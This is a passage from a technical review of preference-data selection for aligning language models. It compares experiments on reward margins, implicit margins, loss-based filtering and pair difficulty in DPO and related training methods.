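GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) appears to contradict Wibisono and colleagues' finding for GRPO. In its experiments on four models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, training on the hardest 10% of problems gave the largest gains, up to 47%, and training on easy problems gave the smallest. Only training on the hardest problems brought meaningful gains on AIME 2025, a mathematics test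 much harder than the training problems.

However, a hard example in that study is a problem the base model usually fails, regardless of the gap between any two responses. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a problem the model solves once in eight attempts yields pairs with the widest possible gap, while a problem it always solves yields only ties. Hard problems can therefore supply pairs that Wibisono and colleagues would call easy.

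### Moving one response at a time

Xiao and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison with a real scorer. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the model they were about to train and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. They then picked seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the prompt's mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it.

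Xiao and colleagues made a separate dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings of the seven points, with one preference pair per prompt. Every dataset therefore had the same prompts, number of pairs and source of responses. They used DPO to train four models on each dataset: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version after SFT and an instruction-tuned version.

In the next table, the chosen response is always the highest-scoring one, and only the rejected response changes. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent. The margins are approximate and are based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, which puts the best of 200 responses about 2.7 SDs above the mean on average.

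| Rejected response | Margin in SDs | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs above the mean | 0.7 | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |
| 1 SD above the mean | 1.7 | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| At the mean | 2.7 | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| 1 SD below the mean | 3.7 | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| 2 SDs below the mean | 4.7 | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
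| Lowest | 5.5 | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |

The narrowest margin gave the worst result for every model. Lowering the rejected response's score below the mean gave the instruction-tuned Llama almost no further improvement, while the instruction-tuned Mistral kept improving until that score was two standard deviations below the mean.

Scoring errors could explain part of this pattern. If half of the variance in ArmoRM's scores were error, it would misorder about 30% of pairs at a margin of 0.7 SDs, 11% at 1.7 and 3% at 2.7, so widening the margin further would remove few errors. The one-half share is only an assumption, but it would produce the steep rise and then the levelling off seen in the two Llama models.

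The next table, from the same experiment, shows how much response quality matters when every pair is two SDs apart.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 2 SDs below | 14.30 | 38.79 | 12.51 | 24.84 |
| 1 SD above | 1 SD below | 17.53 | 43.71 | 13.69 | 29.58 |
| 2 SDs above | At the mean | 18.55 | 47.81 | 16.66 | 26.75 |

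Moving both responses up the scale raised the instruction-tuned Llama's win rate by 9 points. A higher-scoring chosen response could matter more than a wider margin. In three of the four models, the pairs in the last row did better than pairs whose responses were three SDs apart but whose chosen response was only one SD above the mean.

However, a good chosen response did not make up for a very narrow margin. Among pairs one SD apart, the instruction-tuned Llama reached 34.63% when the chosen response was two SDs above the mean and 36.00% when it was one SD above. Both Mistral models also did worse with the highest-quality pairs than with the next-highest.

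None of the 21 datasets that Xiao and colleagues compared contains pairs with scores as close as those small-margin selection would pick. With 200 responses, neighbouring scores near the middle of the distribution are only about 0.01 SDs apart on average. The results suggest that training on such pairs would work very badly, but this comparison did not test it.

An SD also corresponds to a different reward gap on each prompt. In two examples from Xiao and colleagues, one SD of ArmoRM's scores was 0.0042 on one prompt and 0.0097 on the other. Pairs taken from the same two points of the distribution therefore had more than twice the absolute margin on the second prompt.

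### Why the lowest-scoring response is a poor choice

For a given chosen response, a rejected response two SDs below the mean usually trained a better model than the lowest-scoring response, even though the lowest-scoring response gave a wider margin. This held in 18 of the 20 possible comparisons. Both exceptions were instruction-tuned models with a chosen response one SD below the mean, so the rejected response at two SDs below left a margin of only one SD.

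Xiao and colleagues tracked the training loss with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. The loss fell furthest when the lowest-scoring response was the rejected one, but the resulting models did worse than those trained on less extreme pairs, which they attribute to overfitting. The loss stalled when the rejected response was two standard deviations above the mean, which they interpret as underfitting.

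Another possible explanation is that broken or misjudged responses, though rare, are especially likely to be the lowest-scoring of 200. A model can separate an empty or garbled response from a good one without learning anything about quality, and training on a misjudged response teaches it something false.

Under either explanation, the usual rule of pairing the best response with the worst would give poorer results as developers sample more responses, and it did. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Xiao and colleagues cite a published win rate of 48.2% with five responses per prompt, while their own run of the same rule with 400 responses reached 42.0%. Differences in implementation may explain some of the gap, but in Xiao and colleagues' own runs with 5 to 200 responses, none of the four models improved steadily.

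They therefore recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. With 400 samples, this rule reached 49.1%. They describe the lowest of five as a good stand-in for a response two SDs below the mean, though for normally distributed scores it is on average only about 1.2 SDs below. The table above shows little difference between one and two SDs for the Llama models, but the difference was 2.3 to 2.5 points for the Mistral models.

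### Filtering a dataset that people have labelled

Many developers have an existing dataset and cannot choose among hundreds of new responses. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They trained a reward model on about 120,000 human-labelled pairs, then used it to score the same pairs. They measured each pair's preference difference, which is the absolute gap between its two rewards.

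They kept between 40% and 100% of the pairs, starting with the widest gaps, trained a new reward model on them, and used that model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. They used random selections of the same size as controls and kept the original ratio of helpful to harmless pairs in the filtered data. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses on 512 test samples.

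The table shows win rates in per cent, with the share of pairs kept in brackets. In the last row, DPO replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning, and pairs are ranked by the absolute margin of a DPO-trained model.

| Model | After SFT only | All pairs | Best random selection | Best selection by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
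| Mistral-7B | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B with DPO | 53.1 | 66.8 | 62.2 (90%) | 73.6 (60%) |

Selection by gap beat the best random selection by 6 to 11 points. Lin and colleagues used the test results to choose the best share of pairs for each method, so all these figures are probably a little high. The best share overall was about 50% to 60%. They attribute the decline in performance at smaller shares to pairs that all express the same simple preferences.

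They also tried the opposite rule, keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps. The resulting reward models were less than 50% accurate, worse than guessing. Random label noise alone would leave accuracy at or above 50%, so the labels on these pairs must have tended to contradict the test labels.

This may be because the scorer had already trained on the labels of the pairs it was scoring. If a label was wrong, that training would favour the worse response while the scorer's general knowledge favoured the better one, and the two effects could cancel, leaving a small gap. Small gaps in this experiment would then mark mislabelled pairs as well as pairs of similar quality.

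A check with GPT-4 is consistent with that explanation. Lin and colleagues had it judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, it agreed with the original label less than half the time, and fewer than 40% of the pairs got the same verdict all 12 times. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it agreed with the label 83% of the time, and more than half of the pairs got the same verdict all 12 times.

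Reward models trained on filtered pairs ranked about as many test pairs correctly as those trained on random selections, but they had higher "calibrated accuracy". Lin and colleagues compute this measure by applying the logistic function to the predicted reward gap, so a higher value means that the model predicts larger gaps. Selecting pairs with wide gaps should have this effect because it exaggerates the differences that a reward model learns.

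Larger predicted gaps could still explain some of the improvement in the language models. In reinforcement learning, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A reward model with larger gaps therefore pushes the language model further from that point, unless the developer rescales the rewards. A control that matched the scale of the rewards would show how much of the benefit came from better data.

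### A theory that also favours near ties

Lin and colleagues support their method with a calculation of how far one label can distort the loss. Suppose the reward gap between the preferred response and the other is Δ, and the preferred response wins with probability *p* = σ(Δ). With many labels, the loss for the pair would be a weighted average of the losses for the two possible outcomes. A dataset with one label records only the win. The squared difference between the two losses is

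$$\big[p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta) - \log\sigma(\Delta)\big]^2 = (1-p)^2\,\Delta^2$$

They then average the two factors separately across the dataset and conclude that the distortion falls as *p* rises and becomes more consistent. But *p* depends on Δ, so the factors should not be averaged separately. The table shows their product for individual pairs.

| Reward gap Δ | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3 | 5 |
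|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference in loss | 0 | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

The distortion is greatest at a gap of about 1.3 and disappears at an exact tie. A pair with a gap of 0.2 distorts the loss less than one with a gap of 3, because the loss is almost the same whichever of two near-tied responses wins. The formula is therefore a reason to avoid moderate gaps, but not to prefer large gaps to very small ones.

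The case against near-tied pairs is stronger, though, for the gradient of the loss, which training follows. A single label adds random variation to the gradient in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at a tie. The same quantity favours near-tied pairs in the Fisher information, so whether they help overall depends on how many related pairs the model can average over.

The experimental results do not depend on this derivation, and other comparisons with equal numbers of pairs agree with them. Deng and colleagues found that training on 2,000 pairs with external margins near zero gave worse results than training on 2,000 random pairs. Pang and colleagues compared three UltraFeedback subsets of 5,000 pairs each and found that performance rose with the rating margin.

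### Closest and widest pairs of images

Preference pairs are also used to train diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly compared small-margin and maximum-margin selection. They generated four images per prompt, scored them with the reward model ImageReward, and trained with DPO on the pair with the largest score gap, the pair with the smallest, or all six possible pairs.

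Training on only the widest pair for each prompt gave the fastest improvement and the best final score. Training on all six pairs came second, and training on the closest pairs produced only slow improvement.

An example from the same paper shows why the closest pair can be a poor choice even when its images are ranked correctly. Four images, A to D, score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The widest pair is A over D, while the closest is C over D, which marks the third-best image as chosen. The two pairs therefore differ in the quality of the chosen image as well as in the margin.

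The researchers solved this by weighting the images by their scores. A simplified version of DPO on all six pairs weights the four images by rank alone, at 3, 1, −1 and −3, so it makes B more likely and C less likely even though their scores differ by only 0.03. Subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation instead gives weights of about 1.7, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6, so B, C and D all become less likely by similar amounts. Training on all the images with these score-based weights did better than training on only the widest pairs, so the close scores did no harm when the loss took their size into account.

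### Raising the minimum gap

Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum score margin in Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative form of DPO that aims for a model no other model would beat more than half the time. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds. In each round, the model generated new responses, GPT-4o scored them and a response of its own from 0 to 6, and the model trained with DPO on pairs whose scores differed by at least the minimum margin. Win rates are against GPT-4o, which was also the judge.

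| Minimum margin | Pairs selected | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.60% | 41.23% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.72% | 42.92% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 38.99% | 43.54% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.38% | 40.98% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.13% | 41.93% |

The margin made almost no difference. Length-controlled win rates varied by 2.4 points with no steady trend, and every run beat the untrained model's 31.71%. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting only once, and each raw win rate has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the ranking of the five settings could easily be due to chance.

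The similar results are still informative because the training sets differed so much in size. The 1,815 pairs at the highest threshold fill only about 57 batches of 32, yet they did as well as a set 82 times larger. A developer who could keep only a few pairs would therefore lose little by choosing those with the widest score gaps, but one with plenty of data would have little reason to discard the pairs with one-point gaps.

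This is a much weaker test of near ties than the experiments above. A minimum threshold of 1 includes wide gaps as well as narrow ones, and the average scores of the chosen and rejected responses still differ by about two points at that setting. No run used only pairs with narrow gaps, and none used every pair. Tsai and colleagues note that the original work on the method compared filtering with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped.

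Other details of the setup may have mattered more than the margin. In the main ablation setup, a run with the same minimum margin of 2 reached 43.90%, 6.2 points more than the corresponding run in the table. The margin experiment used its own scripts and limited each round to 2,000 training steps, but Tsai and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap came from these differences and how much from chance.

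### Prompts whose responses are all good

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a filtering method that favours close scores. The method sorts preference data by the quality of the responses and by how much their scores vary, using scores from an LLM judge, a reward model or a comparison with reference answers. Training on the 33% of samples with high quality and low variability matched or beat training on the full dataset on MT-Bench, Evol-Instruct and AlpacaEval.

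If the responses to a prompt have similar scores, any pair made from them has a small margin. The result therefore supports using close pairs of good responses. It doesn't establish that the small margin helped, because the selection also raised the quality of the responses. Comparing high-quality samples with low and high variability would separate the effect of margin from the effect of quality.

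In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues use the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses to judge the prompt. They assume that poor prompts lead to low-quality responses that vary widely, so they filter prompts by this gap and by the rejected response's score, and they report large gains. A vague request such as "Tell me about the bank" might produce one good answer about finance and another about rivers, and their score gap would reflect the ambiguity of the request more than the quality of the writing.

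These methods conflict less with Xiao and colleagues' results than they appear to. Lee's and Yu's groups choose among prompts, where a wide score gap may mean that the prompt is bad. Xiao and colleagues choose among responses to the same prompt and measure the gap relative to the spread of that prompt's scores. A prompt with consistently good responses can still provide a pair four standard deviations apart, even if the pair's absolute margin is small. A developer could therefore filter prompts for consistent quality and then avoid the closest pairs within each prompt.

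### What else changes with the margin

Changing the margin usually changes several other things about the training data. The table compares four of the experiments.

| Comparison | Prompts | Number of pairs | Source of the responses | Quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Same in some comparisons |
| Lin and colleagues, widest gaps against random | Different | Same | Not controlled | Not controlled |
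| Images, widest pairs against closest | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Tsai and colleagues | Different | Different | Different | Nearly the same |

Tsai and colleagues kept the chosen responses similar by requiring a score of at least 5, so raising the margin threshold mostly lowered the quality of the rejected responses. It also increased the share of chosen responses written by GPT-4o.

No experiment can fully separate the effect of the margin from the effect of response quality, because changing the margin requires changing at least one of the two scores. Xiao and colleagues kept the chosen response fixed, so the rejected response got better as they narrowed the margin. At the narrowest setting, DPO trained the model to avoid responses that scored higher than about 98% of its own output, which could harm the model even if every label were correct.

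Their data also allow a comparison in which the gap widens while the average of the two scores stays at the mean. Pairs one SD either side of the mean gave the instruction-tuned Llama a win rate of 43.71%. Pairs two SDs either side gave 48.18%, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave 43.11%. The two-SD pairs were also best for both base models, while the instruction-tuned Mistral did slightly better with the highest-lowest pairs. The advantage of wide but not extreme margins therefore doesn't depend on holding one particular response fixed.

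Length is harder to rule out. A scorer that favours long answers will give wide margins to pairs that differ greatly in length. Length-controlled win rates do not solve this, because they adjust the evaluation and not the training pairs. In Tsai and colleagues' experiment, the average length of the trained model's answers fell from 2,978 to 2,542 characters as the minimum margin rose.

Scoring errors are another confound, since they are more common among pairs with narrow margins. Wibisono and colleagues use an oracle that removes the scorer's errors, while Xiao and colleagues control the prompts, the number of pairs and the source of the responses. No experiment reported in detail here removes all of these confounds. A stronger test would fix the chosen response, match the lengths of the rejected responses, and score the close pairs repeatedly to confirm their order.

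The experiments by Xiao's, Lin's and Tsai's groups also used only language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Wibisono and colleagues found that smaller base models benefit most from easy pairs, so near-tied pairs may hurt much larger models less.

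## Experiments that rank pairs by a model's own margin

Two studies from 2025 rank preference pairs in almost the same way and keep opposite ends of the ranking, yet both report gains. Qi and colleagues train on the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins. Gao, Li and colleagues, in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop the pairs with the highest validation loss, which also have the lowest implicit margins. In both studies, the margin comes from a DPO-trained model rather than an outside rater.

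The results conflict less than they seem to. The lowest implicit margins are negative, so many of the disputed pairs are not near ties. On UltraFeedback, which both groups used, Qi and colleagues' selection only matched training on the full dataset, while Gao and colleagues' beat it.

### Keeping the lowest margins

Qi and colleagues compute margins with a Llama-3-8B model after several rounds of DPO, using its SFT checkpoint as the reference. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They then train two other models on these pairs, a reward model built on Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO.

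They repeat this on four datasets. SHP has 385,000 pairs with human preferences, while Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000) have synthetic ones. The table shows the reward models' percentage accuracy on RewardBench. The Chat-Hard category contains trick questions and answers with subtle flaws.

| Dataset | Pairs used | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Reported total |
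|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | All | 82.0 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 56.2 | 70.1 |
| | Random 10% | 78.7 | 51.6 | 77.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 |
| | Lowest 10% | 80.7 | 63.4 | 80.6 | 55.3 | 70.6 |
| Skywork | All | 86.0 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| | Random 10% | 86.6 | 64.3 | 77.8 | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| | Lowest 10% | 88.0 | 77.9 | 84.5 | 61.4 | 75.9 |
| UltraFeedback | All | 79.5 | 60.3 | 74.2 | 70.6 | 73.9 |
| | Random 10% | 78.4 | 59.8 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
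| | Lowest 10% | 81.0 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 69.0 | 73.3 |
| RLHFlow | All | 72.9 | 71.3 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 75.6 |
| | Random 10% | 71.5 | 69.4 | 79.1 | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| | Lowest 10% | 80.6 | 71.0 | 82.2 | 69.9 | 75.2 |

By the reported totals, the selected pairs beat a random tenth on every dataset but beat the full dataset only on SHP. The paper claims that its method surpasses full-data training in "over 67.5% of cases", but it does so in only 11 of the 20 comparisons in this table. The paper describes the totals as averages, but most do not equal the average of the four categories. With plain averages, the selected pairs would beat the full dataset on every dataset except Skywork.

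Accuracy on the Chat-Hard category, where pairs from near the decision boundary should help most, improved on three datasets. The largest gain was on Skywork, from 68.9% to 77.9%. Reasoning accuracy fell on all four datasets. On Skywork it dropped from 83.5% to 61.4%, but small-margin selection was not the main cause, because the random tenth reached only 63.4% and the other 10% selections were also between 63% and 64%. The choice of pairs did matter on RLHFlow, where the random tenth lost less than 2 points of reasoning accuracy and the lowest-margin tenth lost more than 7.

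The next table shows the DPO-trained models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The last column shows results for Qi and colleagues' version of Gao and colleagues' method, limited to 10% of the data.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest-margin 10% | Easiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 17.46 |
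| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.09 |

The lowest-margin pairs beat random ones by about a point in each comparison. With 805 questions, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so no single difference is convincing, though all four are in the same direction. On Skywork, training on a random tenth of the pairs also beat training on the full dataset, which suggests that more than half of the improvement there came from using fewer pairs.

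### What a signed ranking selects

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so a margin of −3 comes before a margin of 0. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. The selecting model is nearly indifferent on 500 of them, confidently agrees with the label on 400, with margins of 3, and confidently disagrees on 100, with margins of −3. Those last 100 pairs are the lowest 10% by signed margin. A rule that kept the 100 smallest *absolute* margins would pick only nearly tied pairs, so the two selections would not overlap.

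Whether real datasets look like this depends on how often the selecting model disagrees with the labels. If it disagrees on more than 10% of the pairs, every pair in the lowest tenth has a negative margin. Disagreement at that level is likely, given that a DPO model in Yang and colleagues' experiments disagreed with the annotator on more than a third of the pairs, even where its margins were large. Qi and colleagues do not report how many of their selected pairs have negative margins, so their results may reflect the effect of pairs that contradict the selecting model more than the effect of near ties.

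Such pairs could be useful corrections or label flips. Results for different selection sizes on SHP suggest that many of the pairs with the lowest margins are bad. The reward model's total was 62.8% when trained on the lowest 5% of pairs, 70.6% with 10%, and 71.1% with 15%, and it levelled off at around 70% with larger selections. Too little data probably doesn't explain the poor result at 5%, because that selection still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback selection that reached 73.3%.

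Deng and colleagues got very poor results with the pairs that had the most negative implicit margins. This supports the same conclusion, though the weaker model they used to select pairs may have made more mistakes of its own.

In Qi and colleagues' tests, it mattered little which model selected the pairs. Margins from Gemma 2 or Tulu 3 models gave totals of about 75% on Skywork, close to the 75.9% from Llama. Dividing each response's implicit reward by its length lowered the total to 74.2%. Without that division, the rule favoured longer responses, because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens and can become more positive or more negative as a response gets longer.

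### Dropping the highest losses

Gao and colleagues first tested whether a preference pair's difficulty is stable across training runs. They tracked 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 DPO runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In each run, they recorded the step after which each pair's implicit margin stayed above 0.4. The runs used different training data and random seeds, but the models learned the pairs in much the same order.

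Tracking every pair after every update is expensive, so their method, Selective DPO, uses a cheaper measure:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Compute the DPO loss of every pair under the model that did not train on it.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

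This validation loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average step at which a model learned the pair. A pair with implicit margin *z* has a loss of −log σ(*z*), which is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at 0 and 2.13 at −2. Sorting pairs from highest loss to lowest therefore gives the same order as sorting them from lowest signed margin to highest, apart from small changes due to averaging.

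The table compares Selective DPO, trained on the easiest 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, with ordinary DPO, trained on all of them. Results are in per cent. GSM8K is a test of school-level maths.

| Test | Mistral-7B, all pairs | Mistral-7B, easiest half | Llama-3-8B, all pairs | Llama-3-8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
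| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The win-rate gains are much larger than those Qi and colleagues reported, but some of the difference may not come from the selection. Gao and colleagues took the win rates for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method. They chose the 50% cut-off from experiments on AlpacaEval's questions, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge, so the AlpacaEval results are not fully independent of that choice. The raw win rates also rose more than the length-controlled ones, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers.

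In further comparisons on four models and two datasets, ordinary DPO got the same tuning. Win rates again dropped when training included the difficult pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as ordering them by difficulty, so the benefit came mainly from leaving the difficult pairs out.

### Are the difficult pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues conclude that label noise is not the primary cause of the drop in performance when training reaches high-loss pairs. Wrong labels could explain the drop, since a flipped label gives a good model a high loss. To test this, they reversed the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small dataset with a reputation for quality. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs.

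The test makes it unlikely that most of the difficult labels are wrong, but it doesn't rule out a large minority. If 30% were wrong, reversing every difficult label would leave 70% wrong. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores raised the length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. That is better evidence for the paper's conclusion, although ArmoRM also makes mistakes.

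Their examples from the Argilla dataset show that pairs at different points in the ranking are difficult for different reasons. In the easiest pairs, a plain answer beats a rambling one full of giggles and stage directions. About 60% of the way up, where performance began to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks are too hard for the model, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. They describe the pairs at the top as likely to be mislabelled or unusual. In one, the rejected response to a yes-or-no question is "Yes." and the chosen response is a gushing paragraph about World Cup tickets.

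That last pair contradicts the style preference a model learns from the easiest pairs, so a model that has learned it will have a strongly negative margin on the pair, not a near tie. Selective DPO removes every pair above a certain loss, which includes both contradictory pairs and true near ties, so its gains do not show which kind is harmful.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether external margins could identify difficult pairs. Pairs with high validation loss tended to have lower margins under ArmoRM and GPT-4, but the distributions for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. Filtering by a judge's scores will therefore remove a quite different set of pairs than filtering by validation loss.

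### Larger models can use more of the data

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity, in which case a larger model should benefit from more of them. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs in order of difficulty, fitted a curve to the win rates, and took the curve's peak as the best share of the data to use.

| Model size | Best share of the pairs |
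|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 63.7% |
| 7 billion | 71.2% |
| 14 billion | 81.3% |

The trend agrees with Wibisono and colleagues' finding that smaller models gain most from easy pairs. Each point is based on ten runs, but all the models come from one family and the dataset has only about 7,000 pairs. The peak of a fitted parabola also depends on the shape of the curve, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The trend may not hold for models many times larger.

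Small models can help sort data for larger ones. Most pairs that were easy for a smaller Qwen model were also easy for a larger one. The 7-billion-parameter model benefited from training on pairs ranked by the 3-billion-parameter model, though less than from training on pairs it had ranked itself.

### Why both groups could find gains

In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments, the easiest 10% of pairs never gave a higher length-controlled win rate than a random 10%, although the easiest pairs produced slightly better reward models on all four datasets. These win rates don't refute Selective DPO, because it kept 50% of the pairs. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs limited training to the simplest examples, and the easiest tenth of the Argilla dataset might be limited in the same way.

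The results on UltraFeedback are fairly consistent. Both groups trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, and their win rates for the full dataset were almost the same, at 18.4% and 18.2%, although they used different judges. Training on the lowest-margin tenth also gave 18.4%, while training on the easiest half gave 24.9%. Low-margin pairs can thus replace the full dataset and use a tenth of the training compute, but a developer with enough compute to train on half of the data may do better with the easy half.

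The two studies also used different models to select pairs. Gao and colleagues computed the losses with versions of the model they were about to train, so a pair with a negative margin would probably be hard for that model to learn. Qi and colleagues used a model that had already had extensive preference training. A pair that is hard for such a model may still be learnable for another. The gradient argument for small margins also applies only to margins computed with the model being trained.

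No experiment in either study separates near ties from reversed pairs. A direct test would divide the pairs into groups with clearly negative, near-zero and clearly positive implicit margins, then train on equal numbers from each group. Deng and colleagues came closest. On all three of their datasets, training on near-zero pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs, but far better results than training on the most negative ones.

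### When the scorer is sure and the model is not

An external score can help to distinguish pairs that the model has yet to learn from pairs whose responses are about equally good. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the external and implicit margins in a measure they call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |m_{\text{ext}}| - |m_{\text{imp}}|$$

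The external margin comes from a reward model, and the implicit margin comes from the model about to be trained. In the derivation of DPO, the implicit margin of a perfectly trained model equals the true reward margin, so the difference between the external and implicit margins measures how much the model still has to learn.

The table applies it to three invented pairs.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
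|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Choosing the largest external margin would select pair B, which the model already separates well. Choosing the smallest implicit margin would select pair C, whose responses the scorer also rates about equally. Choosing the highest alignment potential would select pair A, which is nearly tied for the model but not for the scorer.

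The absolute values guard against scoring errors. In one pair that Huang and colleagues describe, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model scored the correct one 5.5 higher. Without absolute values, the pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that version of the measure. With them, it scores 0.7, which is below average. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on pairs selected with the absolute values. However, the measure gives an equally low score when the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong.

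It also means that the theory does not fully match the method. Huang and colleagues prove that always training on the pair with the largest remaining error takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that the model can adjust each response separately. The proof also uses the distance between the signed margins, which favours the confident disagreements that the practical measure rejects.

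DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. This reward is β times a response's log-probability, divided by the response's length. Because the reward and the external score have different scales, a developer has to tune β. With a very small β, the external margin alone determines the ranking of pairs, and with a very large β, the model's margin alone does.

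The researchers kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, from datasets with UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM scores. Compared with a random 40%, selecting by alignment potential raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by large external margins or by small implicit margins also helped, but less.

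The measure's advantage was less consistent on new prompts written by the model itself. The experiments started with 10,000 pairs and added another 10,000. With SimPO training, Llama reached 43.8% when the added pairs had high alignment potential, 41.1% when they were chosen by external margin and 35.8% when they came from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO training, it reached 42.8% with pairs of high alignment potential and 42.7% with the ordinary prompts.

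### Keeping the middle of the ranking

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends discarding pairs at both ends of the ranking. It builds on influence functions, which estimate how training on one example would change a model's loss on a validation set. In the paper's simplified version, a pair's influence is the dot product of the gradient of its own loss and the average gradient of the validation loss. A large positive value means an update on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

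The researchers tested this on two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. After some DPO training, they divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by influence and continued training on each group separately. With the low-influence pairs, the loss on test pairs rose and their average margin became negative. With the high-influence pairs, the test loss first fell and then rose, as the model widened the margins on some pairs while narrowing them on others. Only the middle group brought steady improvement. Their explanation is that the validation labels are unreliable, so the pairs that match them best are not necessarily the best pairs.

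Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for the larger of the two models. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace influence with two quantities that take about five minutes to compute. The first is the pair's implicit margin under a model trained for a short period. The second, LossDiff, is the pair's loss under that model minus its loss under a copy trained further on the validation set. Their method, LossDiff–IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range of both.

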